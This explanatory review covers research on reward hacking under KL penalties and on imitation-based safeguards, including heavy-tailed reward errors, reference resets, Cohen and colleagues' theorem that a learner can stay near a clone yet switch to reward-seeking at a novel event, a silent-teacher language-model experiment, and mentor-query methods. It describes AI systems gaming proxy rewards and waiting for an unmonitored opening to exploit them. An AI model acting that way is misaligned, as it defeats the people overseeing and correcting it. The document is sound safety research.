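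Suppose the safe, good and hacking policies earn proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5, and the good and hacking policies have divergences of 1 and 2 from the safe one. If each policy's score is its proxy reward minus λ times its divergence, the good policy scores higher than the safe one only if λ is below 1, and higher than the hacking one only if λ is above 3, so no value of λ gives the good policy the highest score. If the hacking policy's divergence were 10, any λ between 1/3 and 1 would.

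The table gives the share of ten training runs in which at least one value of λ worked. The researchers compared occupancy measures using KL divergence and the square root of χ², and the ranges cover the results from both. They also derived the policies from the learned values in two ways, because the divergence depends on how randomly a policy acts.

| Environment | Higher-valued actions more likely | Best action, with 5% random actions |
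|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 40–60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40–50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0–30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the robot can flip a switch that makes worthless rocks appear valuable, and no value of λ worked. These results concern only the ranking of three fixed policies. Training with a penalty could find a fourth policy that improves somewhat on the safe one without hacking.

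Laidlaw and colleagues found such a policy in their own tomato world. Their reference policy was a good policy with 10% random actions, so it was close to the good behaviour and far from exploiting the sprinkler. The safe policy of Opryshko and colleagues came from a version of the task without the misleading object, and it was often too far from the good policy. Neither reference policy was a clone, but one cloned from a few demonstrations could also be either close to the good policy or too far from it.

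Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a reference policy. Before storing a new experience, the learner predicts how it would behave if trained with that experience and if trained without it. It discards the experience if its current reward and value estimates favour training without it. In all seven of their tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data free of reward hacking, which ordinary demonstrations could supply.

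### Errors that are occasionally enormous

In the camera example, the exploit's reward was twice that of honest success. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy rewards whose errors have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the paper, errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

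Suppose that under the reference policy the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The learner copies the reference policy, except that with probability 10/t it produces an error of about t, which raises the average proxy reward by 10. For t = 1,000, it produces such an error in 1% of episodes, and the KL divergence is about 0.16. For t = 1,000,000, it produces one in 100,000 episodes, and the divergence is 0.0003. The gain in proxy reward is the same, but the penalty is now close to zero, and the true reward is no better than before. If large errors were exponentially rare instead, with probability e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10.

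Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and note that a KL penalty on occupancy measures has the same weakness. A χ² penalty is stricter. In the example with t = 1,000, χ² would be about 100,000. But a χ² penalty can fail in the same way if the errors have infinite variance.

Training may not find such a policy. The hacking policies in the proof are one of many families that score well, and the researchers think other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary penalty. Reassuringly, they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under the best penalised policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero. They admit that independence is probably unrealistic.

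They also examined two reward models for chatbots, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that one of the models overrated. A chatbot that produced the best such text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. Both reward models are small by current standards, so larger or more heavily optimised ones may behave differently.

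A bounded reward prevents the policy from gaining through enormous reward errors. A robot that gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise can never be over-rewarded by more than 1, although it can still exploit a faulty success detector.

### Resetting the reference policy during training

Language-model researchers have also tried *reference resets*, in which the current policy becomes the new reference policy at regular intervals and the penalty returns to zero. By the event calculation, this should be dangerous. The probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 18% in the first stage and 100% in the second, even with a KL limit of 2 per stage.

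The formula for the best penalised policy also gives no reason to expect resets to help. Each stage multiplies probabilities by exp(R/λ) again, so three stages lead to the same policy as one stage with a third of the penalty weight. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets can still do better. They trained models to summarise online posts with a learned reward, and used a larger reward model as the true judge. The table gives the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary.

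| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed λ that they tried matched the resets, so a weaker penalty alone does not explain the benefit. They suggest the benefit comes from training longer in each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the policy settles where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. In those regions, the learned reward agreed better with the judge. On this account, narrow peaks in the reward are often errors of the reward model.

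Updating the reference policy in every round had the opposite effect in DITTO, the writing-style method of Shaikh and colleagues, which uses direct preference optimization. Ackermann and colleagues also found that resets hardly helped with direct preference optimization. They suspect this is because there are no such narrow peaks to avoid without a separate reward model.

On a second task, general instruction following, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for the other two. Penalising steep gradients directly, without a reference policy, beat both methods at all three sizes. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this penalty could still lead a learner to a broad region where the proxy reward is wrong.

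## Does staying close to the cloned policy mean staying close to the demonstrator?

The last section assumed that the reference policy seldom does anything harmful. People usually have reason to trust the demonstrator, but a clone is only an estimate of the demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learner can stay close to a good clone and still do things the demonstrator would never do.

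KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so a learner can be close to the clone, and the clone close to the demonstrator, while the learner is far from the demonstrator. Suppose the person in the block task never raises the gripper over the block, and the clone raises it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the person. Then KL(person ‖ clone) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If a learner copies the clone exactly, KL(learner ‖ clone) is zero, but KL(learner ‖ person) is infinite because the learner sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

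Cloning makes the divergence from the person to the clone small, and the penalty limits the divergence from the learner to the clone. Neither limits the divergence from the learner to the person. The earlier bound on harmful events therefore depends on the clone's probability of causing the event, not the person's. If the clone causes it in 1% of episodes, a learner with a divergence of 2 nats from the clone could cause it in up to 58% of episodes, even if the person never would.

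### How a new situation creates an opening

Theorem 1 in the paper is about an idealised imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. This imitator considers every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^(−n). After every recorded action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the action. It then predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but the add-one rule is a simpler method that also averages over possible demonstrators.

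Suppose the bowl is white in every recording, and one day the arm meets a blue bowl. The proof then works as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until a blue bowl appears, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most proxy reward, such as holding the block up to the faulty camera.
2. The recordings contain no blue bowl, so they fit both programs equally well. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is still 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
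3. Every program has such a longer twin. When the blue bowl appears, the twins together therefore hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
4. The imitator's probability for any sequence of actions is thus at least 2^(−Δ) times the reward-seeking policy's. The divergence from that policy to the imitator is at most Δ log 2.

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.) The number of extra bits is

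$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward function, E is the new event, and vξ is a number that fixes how much reward the policy should reach. The constant d covers the code that searches for such a policy. "Add up the rewards" is a very short program, and "the bowl is blue" may be short too.

If Δ is 20 bits, the twins hold about a millionth of the weight, and the divergence is at most 13.9 nats. This limit applies to the total over all the learner's later actions, however many there are. The imitator treats the learner's actions as if the demonstrator had taken them, so after a few reward-seeking actions it predicts more of them.

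The learner can also copy the imitator until the blue bowl appears, which leaves its whole KL budget for afterwards. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it.

### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The limit on the divergence does not depend on the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations only mean that the simplest events are no longer new. Once the data include blue bowls, the learner has to wait for some other new event, such as a blue bowl with the lamp off.

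Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses reaching a particular time step as the event. After a million steps of recording, "step 2^20" has not happened yet and is easy to describe. After a trillion steps, the same is true of "step 2^40", and writing 40 instead of 20 takes about one more bit. By this reckoning, a million times as much data adds only about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence that the switch requires.

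A robot may not last until step 2^40, but it will meet other new events. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the divergence from the demonstrator to the clone shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, because that result averages over the states the demonstrator reaches, where new events become rarer. A reward-seeking learner can save its allowed divergence from the clone for one of those events.

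Replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance* would make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes, so with a limit of 5%, the learner could hack in 5% of episodes even if the reference policy were identical to the demonstrator and never hacked. But quantilisation would keep the switch rare in the example with 20 extra bits.

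### A teacher that stops talking

The researchers also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. A learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the learner a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and each episode lasted 256 tokens.

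An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. Once the learner found a strategy that scored well, the penalty had too little influence, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the learner from improving at all. The researchers therefore built a network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget per episode, and used budgets of 10 and 20.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used almost none, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With a budget of 10, the teacher also moved towards silence but could not make every reply empty.

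GPT-3.5 compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against original Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget 10 against original Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then doubled the episode length but kept the same budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20. A small divergence per token therefore does little to rule out empty replies in a long conversation.

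With a budget of 10, the learner can always do something that the reference policy does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student in this way, so they think the learner was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they could not measure it, and Mixtral's training text may contain many broken or truncated transcripts. If so, silence could be an accurate imitation of the data.

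The experiment supports the claim that a learner can incur a one-time penalty for switching to a simple behaviour and then little further penalty for continuing it. It did not test whether a learner would wait for a new event, or whether more training data would help. The researchers considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full failure, but models have improved greatly since.

Rare outputs that an automated judge overrates pose the same danger as the camera exploit, even if the judge looks accurate on typical ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting the judge with expert labels before training against it. The experts should label a sample that gives more weight to rare outputs that training might make common. If 100 different bad outputs together make up 1% of what the model produces and each needs its own label,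 about 1,500 labels from such a sample are enough, at 95% confidence. Even 7,000 labels of typical outputs would probably leave errors that strong optimisation could exploit. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, this sampling method reduced reward hacking, while labelling typical outputs did not.

### What changes with a handful of demonstrations

With five recordings of the block task, 59% of new episodes start with the block on a spot that no recording covered, so the learner often faces something new from the start.

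A careful Bayesian imitator would be unsure what the person does in a state that no demonstration reached. The add-one rule gives each of four actions probability 1/4 in such a state. The penalty is then 1.39 per step whether the learner always chooses the right action or always chooses a harmful one, so only the reward can steer it away from harm. PostBC widens the clone's range of actions to keep the person's rarer actions available, which brings some of this risk.

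An ordinary neural clone often has the opposite fault. It is overconfident away from the demonstrations, as Rudner and colleagues found. This can put a switch to reward-seeking outside a budget of 10, but it also ties the learner to an extrapolated command that the person might never give.

The one-time penalty in Theorem 1 also depends on the imitator taking in the whole history, which lets it detect a change in behaviour. Many robot clones take in only the current image. Unless the image reveals the change, such a clone keeps predicting normal behaviour, and the learner incurs the penalty again at every step. At 1.39 per step, 100 unusual actions would add up to a penalty of 139. Language models take in the conversation so far, so the theorem describes them better.

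Having only a few demonstrations is therefore enough to make the clone differ from the demonstrator, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem. The more alarming prediction, that the learner will behave well until it can safely stop, needs stronger assumptions. The learner has to be capable enough to find a harmful high-reward strategy and to plan for the right moment. Near-maximal reward has to be harmful, and the KL budget has to cover a long lifetime. If engineers set a new budget for every episode and neither the clone nor the learner remembers earlier episodes, the learner gains nothing by saving its budget for later episodes.

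The number of episodes matters in a similar way with a penalty instead of a budget. At λ = 0.1, a one-off divergence of 13.9 subtracts 1.4 points of reward. That is more than the one extra point the camera exploit earns in a single episode, but far less than the 100 extra points it would earn in 100 episodes if the penalty applied only once for all of them.

The danger also depends on the optimiser. An imitator with a one-in-a-million chance of switching would almost never switch if we sampled from it directly. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would pose a risk of human extinction.

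In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects to the aim of staying near the demonstrator at all, because a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach limits performance, and aim for systems that are somewhat better than people and not catastrophic. Another commenter likens the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggests also penalising unusual summaries of the text, since a summary of the silent conversation would look odd. The commenter notes that someone would have to test this.

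### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed for imitation alone in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This policy keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

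Suppose one plausible model of the person gives an 80% chance of lowering the gripper and a 20% chance of moving it left. Another gives a 60% chance of lowering it, 30% of moving it left and 10% of raising it. The imitator lowers the gripper 60% of the time, moves it left 20% of the time and never raises it. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the person.

If the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The reference policy's probabilities appear in the denominator of the KL divergence, so lowering them can only raise it:

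$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ask}}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{E}})$$

If a learner's budget keeps it within 10 of this imitator, it is therefore also within 10 of the demonstrator. The learner can't take any action that the demonstrator never takes. There may be no way to act within the budget, so the learner must be able to hand over to the demonstrator.

The set contains every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an α of 10⁻⁸. To choose α, an engineer would have to estimate w without knowing the true model. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic.

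### How often would it ask?

The probability of asking tends to zero. If θ_t is that probability at step t and A is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

With four actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 10³², so the bound is not useful for estimating how much of a person's time this would take.

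In a small simulation, the imitator asked far less often than the bound allows. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked 487 times on average, for about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests. The bound would have allowed a sum of about 10⁵⁰. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the half million models included the true one by design.

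The twin programs in Theorem 1 also lead the imitator to query the demonstrator. A twin that is 20 bits longer than the true program has about a millionth of its weight, so α = 10⁻⁸ leaves it in the set. When the twin's event occurs, its output differs from the true program's, and the imitator probably queries. After only five demonstrations, such events are frequent, so the demonstrator would have to step in often. Each answer is a new demonstration in a state the learner has reached, much as in DAgger. Five demonstrations are therefore still not enough, but the method collects the missing ones when they are needed.

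In the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Paul Christiano raised a harder case, in which many harmful models imitate the person perfectly until each deviates at a different moment. Eliminating N such models could take N questions. Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but found it implausible, since early observations should rule out a large share of the wrong models at once. Christiano answered that describing the true model might take 100 bits more than describing a harmful one, in which case the number of questions could be of order 2^100. Cohen guessed that the true model would be shorter, because the description of a harmful model has to include both how to predict the person and when to stop.

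Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs fewer questions when people act predictably. Christiano accepted the sketch for that case, but thought harmful models might still have far too much weight compared with the true model.

### Towards a version that can run

Nobody has a practical version of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks cloned from the same five recordings may all extrapolate to the same wrong command, in which case using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it would not prevent the mistake.

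*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related algorithm that can be run. It draws an output from one of several models and tends to reject it if the other models give it much lower probability. After R rejections, the algorithm gives no answer. If at least s of the models are safe, the risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which ones those are.

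Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a secret number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. With R = 1 it returned no image for 37% of prompts, and with R = 4 it always returned one. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model. Independently trained language models may assign such different probabilities to long texts that the algorithm would almost never return one. Kalai and colleagues did not train a learner against the combined distribution.

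Other work looks for conditions under which asking becomes rare. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that without further assumptions, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall to zero if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones and the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to tasks in which actions have lasting effects. These results do not need the Bayesian calculation, but the learner needs a useful measure of similarity, which is hard to find for camera images.

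*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL penalty and makes the learner itself cautious about new events. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior allows for a reward of −L. After a long run of high rewards in familiar conditions, the learner has little to gain from trying something new and, by its own estimate, much to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is 999 and rewards are otherwise always 1, this happens once the learner assigns a 0.2% probability to all later rewards being −999.

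Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the learner can discover good strategies it would not have risked trying. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that sufficiently simple new events first happen while a mentor is in control. This addresses the opening in Theorem 1, but their agent is again an idealised Bayesian one, and a mentor must still be available whenever something new happens.
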